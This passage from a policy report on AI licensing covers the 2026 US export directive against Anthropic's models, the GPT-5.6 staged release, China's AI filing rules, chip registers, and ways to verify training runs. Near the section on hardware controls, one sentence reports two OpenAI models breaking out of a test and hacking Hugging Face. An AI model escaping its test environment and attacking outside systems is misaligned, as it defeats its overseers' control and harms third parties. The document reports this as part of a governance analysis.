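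Anthropic later repeated the exercise with other models and described the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026). Every model it tried could produce the same exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, attackers could still get elsewhere whatever the recall took from them. But Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the outcome. The administration maintained that the company had failed to take the original warning seriously.

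### Was access to a model an export?

Lutnick cited two legal authorities. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies them as section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets Commerce inform a company that a particular export needs a licence because foreign military intelligence might obtain it. Such an "is informed" letter takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation normally requires. Just Security notes that Commerce had sent these letters fairly regularly to control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but had never sent one to control the use of an AI model.

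The rule fitted the case badly. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, but the letter applied to every foreign national, including citizens of close allies. It is also doubtful that a customer who uses a model over the internet receives an export at all. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argues that giving controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country only if the technology is actually released. A Fable user sends prompts and gets answers, but never sees the weights, architecture or code. Commerce could reply that customers can extract a model's abilities through distillation, but the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program as this kind of export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes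 reconstruct source code from it.

Commerce's past practice also weakened its legal case. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would grant power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked it. Lawfare, however, found the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive set aside.

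Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions in a *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 Act, whether other models had the same capability, and who would decide when access could resume. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of Commerce's export control bureau, later told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law didn't require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

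The controls ended in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. In the exemption letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed under control until 30 June, when Commerce withdrew all the 12 June requirements. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after the directive.

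Anthropic had made concessions by then. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious jailbreaks (techniques for getting around those safeguards), and staff and computing power for joint research. A licensing authority might have imposed much the same conditions, but these came from private negotiations with one company while its main product was offline.

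### The GPT-5.6 preview

While Fable 5 was still unavailable, the government also sought limits on an OpenAI model. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy had asked the company to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Axios called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source explained that the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick wanted to ensure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

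OpenAI complied the next day. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026), it described a limited preview for partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported that the government had to clear customers before they could get access. That would let officials reject a customer, whereas OpenAI's wording could mean only that it told them whom it had chosen. OpenAI added that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. In OpenAI's own tests, the model could identify bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not turn them into a complete working attack on its own.

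The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, then examined GPT-5.6, while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. The June order had not mentioned CAISI. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved a general launch. A White House official disputed this in a statement that Axios added to *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

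### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials went through the framework with leading AI companies, including Meta and Nvidia. The White House declined to release it, although The Next Web pointed out that it is not classified. The benchmarks and the threshold for covered models are classified.

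Outsiders know about the framework mainly through people whom officials or companies briefed. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either of the last two conditions. During a review of up to 30 days, the model would sit in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and employees' access would be limited. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would restrict internal use, which most earlier proposals had neglected, but only during the review. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models close to launch, when a developer may already have used them internally for months.

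Open-weight models fall outside the framework, which reportedly includes a statement that nothing in it restricts them after release. This exclusion spares their developers a review, but it also leaves out the Chinese models that worry Washington most. Some American open-weight developers fear that customers will come to prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition of groups from left and right called in September for the framework to be published. Most open-source developers had been absent from the preview.

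The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unclear, including which models it covered and whether it let companies share them with foreign governments. Anthropic had kept its two-tier approach. On 1 September it made Fable 5.1 generally available and reserved Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). None of the licensing bills had been enacted by December, so the American arrangement still rests on the June order and on export powers that Commerce has shown it will use.

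### Does this amount to licensing?

The fullest case that this amounts to licensing comes from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It concedes that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that the steps together let the president set the standards for new models, choose who gets them early and decide when the public may have them. The directive against Anthropic is central to this argument because it showed other developers what could happen to a model that the government disliked. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, also called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Lutnick helped the critics' case when he described working with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted in GovConWire's *Anthropic Restores Access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos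 5*.

The government's answer relies on the text of the order, which makes participation voluntary and, in section 3(c), disclaims any mandatory licence. A developer that skips the review breaks no rule in the order. On this view, the directive was a separate use of export law to address a particular risk. This answer has some support. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on GPT-5.6 since before the directive, so fear of a similar directive cannot explain all of its cooperation. And if the government did test and approve Fable 5 before launch, the directive did not punish Anthropic for refusing a review.

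The arrangement was voluntary on paper, but in practice the government had something close to a veto over release. One company had apparently done everything officials asked and still lost its product three days after launch. A developer negotiating with the same officials two weeks later had good reason to treat their request as more than a suggestion, because refusing had become very risky for the few companies at the frontier. Under a licensing system, companies would at least have known what they had to show and received a decision they could rely on.

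Several parts of licensed closed development were present in 2026. The government tested models before general release, influenced who received them first, obtained changes to safeguards and had a penalty that it was willing to use. But developers could train models of any size without permission. Neither the order nor the reported framework limited research into algorithms or required companies to keep their methods secret, and developers could still publish their weights. The government also didn't publish the criteria by which it judged models. Government access to models doesn't require secret criteria. RUSI contrasts the American order with the European Union's AI Act, a public statute that lets the EU's AI Office demand information from developers and evaluate their general-purpose models.

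### The AI Diffusion Rule

Earlier, in January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration had issued the AI Diffusion Rule, best known for its limits on chip exports. The rule also created export controls on the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the threshold that later bills adopted. A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to most foreign recipients, with an exception for firms based in the United States and 18 allied countries. Officials would have refused other applications by default.

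The rule did not restrict open-weight models, because published information generally falls outside American export controls. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, since foreigners could already download something better. A developer would thus have needed permission to send its weights to one company in India, but not to post them online. The rule therefore supported companies that had already chosen to keep their weights secret, but did not require secrecy. It also did not restrict training or the use of a model through its developer's service.

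On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding it and said that it had "stifled American innovation". When Commerce wanted to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 thirteen months later, it no longer had the one export category written for model weights. That category would have fitted poorly anyway, because Anthropic's customers never received the weights.

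### China's filing system

China controls public release more openly. Its main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in July 2023. They took effect that August. Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. Regulators can interpret this category broadly enough to cover almost any public chatbot.

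The assessment mostly covers what the service produces. The measures require providers to uphold "core socialist values", use lawful sources of training data, and prevent content that would, for example, incite subversion, promote terrorism or discriminate against people. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical document from February 2024, turned these duties into tests with pass marks. Providers could run the tests themselves or hire an outside assessor, and they submitted the results with their filings.

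| What the assessor samples | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The last test keeps a provider from passing by making its model refuse everything that sounds political. The 2024 document also required companies building services on someone else's foundation model to use one that the authorities had already registered. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

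This is formally a filing, which is a lighter procedure than a licence in Chinese administrative law, but companies generally wait for acceptance before they launch to the public. A provider submits its material to the provincial cyberspace office, which may test the service before passing the case to the national regulator. The regulator publishes lists of the services that have completed the process, and 302 had done so by the end of 2024. As in the United States, the government has more power over release than the procedure's formal name suggests, but Chinese companies can at least read the rules and prepare for the tests.

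The system is still far from a licence to develop. Article 2 exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a laboratory can train a model of any size and use it internally without filing under these measures. The duty to file depends on the service and its audience, with no threshold for compute or dangerous capability, so even a modest public chatbot may require a filing. The measures also do not require secrecy, and Chinese developers have published the weights of some of their strongest models, including Kimi K3.

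## What would control of AI chips require?

China's rules and the American framework both apply when a developer is about to release a model, so neither would reveal a company that was training one in secret. A licensing authority would need another way to find such a company, and most proposals rely on tracking chips.

### Why chips are the easiest input to govern

Sastry and colleagues prefer chips to data, algorithms or trained models as a point of control because chips are physical, hard to hide in large numbers and made by only a few firms. Officials can also measure computing power.

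Counting chips is useful because the number of chips limits how much training their owner could have done. A site with 1,000 H100s running at full speed for a year can perform at most about 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An inspector who has counted the chips therefore knows, without reading any code, that the site did not complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP that year.

An AI chip goes through several companies before it reaches a data centre. A company such as Nvidia designs the circuits. A foundry, usually TSMC, makes the processor, using extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only ASML builds. Memory makers supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Another plant packages the parts, and a server maker installs the result. Scher and colleagues reported in 2025 that Nvidia designed the vast majority of AI chips and that two or three companies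 dominated HBM. They thought that only two or three plants could run the TSMC process used to make most AI chips.

Fabrication and lithography are still bottlenecks, according to Epoch AI's 2026 account of the industry. Nvidia's lead in design is easier to erode, since Google and others now design their own chips. That matters little for tracking as long as all the designers use the same foundry. The memory supply remains a useful place to count chips because an AI chip cannot work without memory. China's growing domestic industry is the main exception, and a register kept by the United States and its allies would not cover it.

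### Following chips from the factory to the scrapyard

Articles V and VI of the MIRI draft describe a complete system for tracking chips. MIRI wrote the draft for an international halt, but a national licensing authority could use most of the same steps.

The first step is a register of existing chips. Each state would have 120 days to find every covered chip cluster, meaning any set above 16 H100-equivalents, and move it into a declared facility. The register would record each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. States would update it at least every 90 days. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. The owner of a smaller cluster might have to move it into a larger building and use it remotely, as customers of cloud companies already do.

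Some proposals skip this step and track only new chips, on the theory that new production will soon dwarf the existing stock. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. If the world had 15 million H100-equivalents, a register that captured 99% of them would still miss 150,000. At 40% of peak speed, that many chips could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in a little over three months. Someone would first have to gather them in one place or link them together, so a register has to record movements as well as owners.

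Under Article VI, monitoring of new chips would begin when a plant fabricates the processor or the memory, and continue through testing, packaging and assembly until the chips reach a declared facility. A plant that inspectors cannot monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Inspectors can tell AI chips from phone chips by their large capacity of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and by their circuits for multiplying matrices, the main operation in AI.

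Starting this early lets inspectors check one stage of production against another. An H100 uses five stacks of HBM. If the memory makers have shipped five million stacks for H100s, enough for a million chips, and the register lists only 900,000 new ones, someone has to account for the other 500,000 stacks. They may be in a warehouse, or they may be inside 100,000 unregistered chips.

Under the draft agreement, a state would give the international technical body 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, even within its own borders. The body would have to approve the move, and inspectors could watch it. Chip sales would normally be allowed between member states but not to outsiders. Chipmaking machines would face stricter rules, because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a country that acquired the machines could leave the agreement and go on making chips for much longer. Selling a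 machine to another member would require the consensus of an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China. The council could also cap annual production so that no state builds up a stockpile before leaving.

The last step is supervised disposal. A broken or surplus chip would count as a working one until officials certified its destruction, and nobody could salvage parts without permission. This matters because large sites discard many chips. If 5% of the 100,000 chips that Halden rents failed each year, its data centre provider would write off 5,000. A dishonest provider could report working chips as failures and sell them. Five thousand working H100s could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in under eight months.

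### Why the line is at 16 chips

The draft's cluster size follows from its two training thresholds, the reporting and approval line at 10²² FLOP and the ban at 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues assume that a small, well-run cluster achieves half its peak speed. For 16 H100s at about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, that gives

16 × (2 × 10¹⁵) × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.

At this rate, the owner of an undeclared cluster could reach the reporting threshold of 10²² in about a week and the prohibition threshold of 10²⁴ in about two years. A run the size of the estimate for Mythos would take the same cluster more than 2,500 years.

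These figures assume that the 16 chips work alone. Ten such clusters networked together would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 72 days at the same efficiency. So the draft forbids owners to network small sets of chips, or to move chips between sites to defeat monitoring. States would also make "reasonable efforts" to track sales of loose chips. The drafters did not require every chip to be registered because they expected few to remain unaccounted for once the clusters were registered.

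The threshold also exempts ordinary users, since very few individuals own half a million dollars' worth of AI chips. Scher and colleagues concede that it might have to drop to eight H100-equivalents, and better algorithms would require lowering it further.

A registration threshold based on training does much less to stop people from running a model. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, less than the 1.5 terabytes needed for Kimi K3's weights. But Nvidia's H200 has the same peak arithmetic rate as the H100, with 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. Sixteen H200s would therefore count as 16 H100-equivalents and escape the register, yet their combined 2.26 terabytes could hold the whole model. This gap is tolerable under the MIRI draft because it permits people to keep using existing models. Under licensed closed development, somebody with a stolen copy of a frontier model might be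 able to run it on chips that the authority had never counted.

### How small a cluster can inspectors find?

Large sites can be detected by their electricity use. An H100 draws about 700 watts, and the rest of the server and the cooling can roughly double that. The table below assumes 1.4 kilowatts per chip and half of peak speed, and includes Scher and colleagues' judgement of how hard each size of cluster would be to find.

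| H100s | Power | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 3 hours | 12 days | Easy |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 28 hours | 4 months | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 140 kW | 4 months | 32 years | Possibly quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 22 kW | 2 years | 198 years | Challenging |

A data centre that draws 140 megawatts uses as much power as a small city and needs its own substation. Intelligence agencies probably already know where most of them are. A hundred chips need less power than many supermarkets and would fit in the back room of an office, so the authorities would have to rely on records and people to find them. Scher and colleagues suggest compulsory reporting, sales and financial records from chip distributors, and interviews with technicians who build data centres. Whistleblowers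 and police investigations could uncover some of the chips that these methods miss.

Governments could also declare their sites in stages, with those above 100,000 H100-equivalents declared in the first ten days and those above 10,000 in the following 30. Inspectors could then add staff as the job got harder, but a dishonest government would have extra weeks to divide a large cluster into small ones.

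Enforcing a halt requires finding much smaller clusters of chips than enforcing a licence does. Under the MIRI draft, 100 hidden chips are a serious concern because they could reach the prohibited threshold in four months. A licence that began at 10²⁶ FLOP would apply to clusters of several thousand chips, since finishing a run of that size in a year takes about 3,200 H100s. The authority could require registration at 1,000 H100-equivalents and leave universities and most companies alone. This is a strong practical argument for licensing over a halt, at least while the dangerous models are also the most expensive to train. If the authority had to keep lowering its registration line to keep a particular capability out of circulation, it would end up searching for clusters as small as those prohibited under the MIRI draft.

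### Telling training from inference

After finding a cluster, a regulator must still determine what its owner is doing with it. Most companies with AI chips use at least some of them to run models for customers, and a regulator could hardly shut those services down while it looked for illegal training. Article VII of the draft lets chips in declared facilities keep running if inspectors can confirm that their use is allowed. Otherwise, the owner must power the chips down, and someone must keep checking that they stay off.

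Training and inference place different demands on a data centre. In training, thousands of chips work on one model and must repeatedly combine their results so that they all hold the same updated weights. In inference, a small group of chips can hold a full copy of the model and serve its own share of users, so little data needs to pass between groups. Training also tends to keep chips close to full load for weeks, whereas demand for a chatbot falls at night.

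Inspectors could measure much of this from outside the chips, with power meters, heat sensors and network traffic monitors. These instruments already exist, and they would quickly expose a supposed chatbot service whose chips exchanged huge volumes of data at four in the morning. But an operator who knew what the inspectors were looking for could disguise the pattern, for example by running real customer traffic alongside the training. Reinforcement learning is also harder to distinguish from serving customers, because the model spends much of its time producing answers and updates its weights only in between. The measurements would therefore be more useful for choosing which sites to investigate than for determining whether a site was training a model.

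A more forceful method is to limit the speed of connections between groups of chips so that large training runs become impractical. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, each update takes two bytes per parameter, and the run needs 100,000 updates. Two groups of chips would then have to exchange two terabytes per update. Over a one-gigabit-per-second link, each exchange would take about 4.4 hours, and the whole run would take about 50 years. The limit would barely slow inference, because a thousand-word answer to a customer is only a few kilobytes. An inspector can check a cable without seeing the weights or the data, and data centres could install slower links now.

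The weakness of this method is its assumption that developers will keep training as they do today. Researchers have worked on techniques that let distant groups of chips exchange updates much less often. If the groups in the example exchanged data only once every 500 steps, the run would need 200 exchanges, which would take 37 days over the same slow link. The MIRI draft therefore also restricts research into decentralised training. Restricting links would also be useless at Halden's site, where the licence permits training and the inspector has to confirm that Halden is training the approved model.

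The inspector can check the declared work by rerunning part of it. Halden would keep a record of its code, its data and periodic copies of the weights. The inspector would choose segments of the run at random, repeat them on trusted hardware, and check that each led from one saved copy of the weights to the next. A small sample can be enough. If Halden had falsified 5% of its segments, checking 60 chosen at random would catch at least one false segment about 95% of the time, because 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95. The results would not match exactly, because large clusters add numbers in a slightly different order each time, so the inspector would need to know how much difference this can cause.

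Rerunning jobs checks only the work that Halden declares. To find undeclared work, the inspector would compare the total declared work with what the chips could have done. If the meters show that all 100,000 chips were busy throughout June, but the declared jobs account for only 70,000 of them, Halden would need to explain what the other 30,000 were doing. Scher and colleagues think verification research is still at an early stage, and they would start with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips, supported by tamper-proof cameras.

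### Controls built into the chips

Regulators could rely less on people if the chips enforced some of the rules. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature of a chip, or of the software built into it, that restricts or reports how the owner uses the chip. It might record how much arithmetic the chip has done, limit how many other chips it can connect to, or shut it down if its permit has expired. Sastry and colleagues discuss a version in which a risky training run could not start until several parties had all consented, so neither the developer nor a single government could authorise it alone.

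None of these mechanisms is ready to use against a determined state. Scher and colleagues rely on 2024 estimates by Aarne, Fist and Withers, which put good solutions two to five years away and weaker ones within months. The two-to-five-year estimate assumes that a capable government might try to defeat the mechanism but would face serious consequences if others caught it. In November 2025 Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress since the estimate, so they applied the same range from that date, giving late 2027 to late 2030. Installing the mechanisms would take more time. They thought engineers might retrofit existing chips in one or two years if a register already showed where the chips were. Based on the 2024 estimates, new chips with the features built in would take about four years.

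Inspections would have to come before hardware mechanisms, although some advocates of these mechanisms hope to avoid intrusive inspections. A regulator cannot retrofit a chip it hasn't found, and an owner can refuse to install new firmware. Current chips probably also have security flaws that would let their owners get around remote monitoring. Better hardware might later reduce the number of inspectors needed. A remote off switch would create another danger, since anyone who stole the means to operate it could disable a country's AI services.

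Even perfect measurement of training would leave the use of finished models largely unmonitored. Scher and colleagues find it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than that an existing one is doing nothing dangerous. In August 2025 they did not think this gap mattered much, because existing models did not seem able to contribute substantially to the creation of superintelligence. It matters more a year later. Two OpenAI models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face while they were running, and a system that monitored only for illegal training would not have flagged it.

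### Secrets that inspectors would see

Verification is awkward for a closed regime because it requires companies to show outsiders what their licences oblige them to protect. Rerunning a segment of training exposes the most, since the inspector needs the code, data and weights. Power readings expose much less, though a competitor could still infer from them when a large run began and how big it was.

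The MIRI draft includes rules to limit this exposure. Inspectors would examine training data and code under supervision, a log would record what they looked at, and they could not take storage devices out of the building. These rules would stop an inspector from leaving with a copy of the weights, but a skilled one could still remember an important training method. A national authority could vet its inspectors and restrict where they work afterwards. An international authority would have to admit citizens of rival states, whom many supporters of closed development most want to keep from learning these methods.

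The problem is harder at military sites. Armed forces and intelligence agencies may well own more than 16 H100-equivalents for work unrelated to training frontier models, and they will not want foreigners inside. Article VII would allow more automated monitoring and fewer visits at such sites. Scher and colleagues admit that this unequal treatment could make the agreement look unfair. A government with a secret project would also be likely to hide it in a building that inspectors may not enter.

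The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles offers a possible compromise. Inspectors stationed outside certain former missile plants could weigh departing vehicles and sometimes X-ray them, but could not go inside. The equivalent for a data centre would be meters at the perimeter. Scher and colleagues think these would give some clues but not reasonable assurance, because a trained model, unlike a missile, does not have to leave by truck.

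### American chip controls in late 2026

The United States has no register of AI chips. Its controls apply to exports, and since October 2022 it has used them to limit China's access to advanced chips. The latest controls are in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security that took effect on 19 November.

Previously, a Chinese company that could not import the best chips could rent them from a data centre in another country. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that supplies significant computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies with headquarters or a parent company in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Commerce will decide applications case by case.

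Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a score of about 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s. That is 47 times MIRI's threshold and allows substantial training. At half of peak speed, 750 H100s would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about five months and 10²⁶ in a little over four years.

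The rule counts "linked data centers" together, so an owner cannot avoid the threshold by dividing chips among buildings that work as a single system. The rule also applies to chips after their first sale. If a data centre in Malaysia bought its chips for local customers and later began renting large numbers of them to a Chinese company, it would then need a licence. Sites that already had such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days to keep serving them.

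The November rule is a neater use of export law than the directive against Anthropic because it attaches the licence to the hardware, which avoids most of the dispute over whether remote access is an export. Morrison Foerster still considers some of the department's statements about the legality of earlier data centre projects contestable.

In other respects, the rule depends on facts that are hard to check. Its licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop. A customer can use the same chips to train a language model, so enforcing this exemption requires knowing what the customer is computing. The rule relies on exporters and data centres to find this out through due diligence, and has nothing like the meters and reruns of Article VII.

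The Bureau of Industry and Security also named Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as countries with a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips there unless the customer or its parent company is headquartered in the United States, in which case they must file reports. The same rule formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its export category for model weights.

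China can still buy some advanced chips legally. Washington allows sales of Nvidia's H200 case by case, but Congress is trying to ban sales of the company's next generation, Blackwell (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which would give Congress power over advanced chip exports, require businesses to track their chips, and push allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

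Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, said the bill would ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. It would also make Commerce require a licence for remote access to AI chips, McGuire said, which would go beyond November's control on the hardware. According to McGuire, the equipment measure is weaker than its original version but would still stop China from buying several important tools that it can buy now. The House had not voted on the bill when the text appeared. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so these provisions have a much better chance of becoming law than the licensing bills.

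### Smuggling and proof of location

An export licence does little good if the chips are diverted after the sale. The case that has drawn the most attention in Congress involves Megaspeed and a Singapore investigation into chip diversion. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that lawmakers are examining whether American officials mishandled the case, and that House Democrats have asked for the records. Interest grew after revelations that Nvidia's Jensen Huang had a personal relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Shepardson and Freifeld report that American officials accuse the executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies, and that Huang has denied sharing sensitive information. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the November rule as the first policy response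 to the affair.

The case has produced political momentum but little data. It suggests that a large buyer can attract suspicion long after the chips have arrived, but it provides no estimate of how many chips smugglers move in a year. That number is hard to obtain without a register like the one MIRI proposes. A seller knows how many chips it shipped to Singapore, but not how many are still there unless someone inspects the site or the chips' location can be verified remotely.

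The tracking provision in the defence bill grew out of the Chip Security Act, which its sponsors introduced in May 2025. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three ways to comply with the act as drafted. Inspectors could visit the site, the company could attest that the chips are where they should be, or, under the strictest option, the chips could respond to location signals.

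In the usual design for location signals, a trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the answer after ten milliseconds, the signal took at most five in each direction, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres and cannot be in mainland China. A smuggler can make a chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer. The method fails if somebody extracts the chip's secret key and puts it in another device near the server. It also would not reveal that a data centre in a permitted country was renting its chips to a prohibited customer.

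The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether this would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the act, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately agreed that the company could meet them. The representatives put nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account fits the physics better than the association's, because measuring a signal's delay is routine on any network. Protecting the key inside a chip that a smuggler can take apart is a harder engineering problem.

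The Chip Security Act might not require location signals. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that a House committee passed in March. That version would give Commerce up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips, and would let it choose among several types, including "periodic on-site audits". Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand. The objection is sound, because an owner who had sold half of a shipment could borrow similar chips for the day, and only a check of serial numbers would reveal the substitution. MIRI's draft provides for challenge inspections, which a state can demand when it suspects a violation.

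The committee's text covers chips that companies export or transfer within a foreign country. It would not cover the 100,000 H100s that Halden rents if they stayed in the United States, and the November rule would not put them on a register either. American officials may therefore soon know more about where Nvidia's chips are in Malaysia than in Texas. A licensing authority would need domestic records too, because most of the companies it would license train their models in the United States.

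## Why and how would algorithm research be restricted?

The main argument for restricting research as well as hardware is that even a complete register of chips would become less useful each year as training methods improved. The strength of this argument depends on how fast the methods improve and how many chips researchers need to improve them.

### How fast training gets cheaper

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much compute it saves. If a new method needs a tenth of the FLOP to match an old one, they count it as a tenfold gain. Part of the saving comes from better training data, so Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses the broader term "software progress".

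*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate. It compared 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute required to reach a fixed level of performance in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, halved every 8.4 months. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the 95% confidence interval as 4.5 to 14.3 months. MIRI and many others rely on this estimate when they assume that the compute required falls roughly threefold each year.

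The rate determines how long a compute threshold stays useful. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that takes C₀ FLOP today will take C₁ after

t = ln(C₀ / C₁) / ln r years.

With r = 3, the compute needed to train a model that requires a licence today would fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP in ln 100 / ln 3, or about 4.2 years, putting it far below the threshold. After 6.3 years, training would take 10²³ FLOP, which 16 H100s could complete in about ten weeks. MIRI's register would not list a cluster of that size.

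Most newer estimates are faster, and all are very uncertain. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, C, and related it to training compute, F:

C = k ln F + b.

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from three families of Llama, Meta's open-weight models, because the models within a family differ in size but share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a fixed score fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. This factor depends heavily on k. Estimating k from one Llama family alone gives a factor of 4, and estimating it from another gives 20.

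MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used a simpler method. For each level of capability, it fitted a line through the models that had reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average. This measures the fall in compute that later developers need to match an existing capability, which is what matters to a regulator trying to stop that capability from spreading. But each line rests on only a few models, and Epoch AI notes that the method has sometimes produced absurd results, such as 30,000-fold a year. Epoch AI's own best guess for all stages of training is tenfold a year.

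| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute | Time from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2024 estimate | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 4.2 years |
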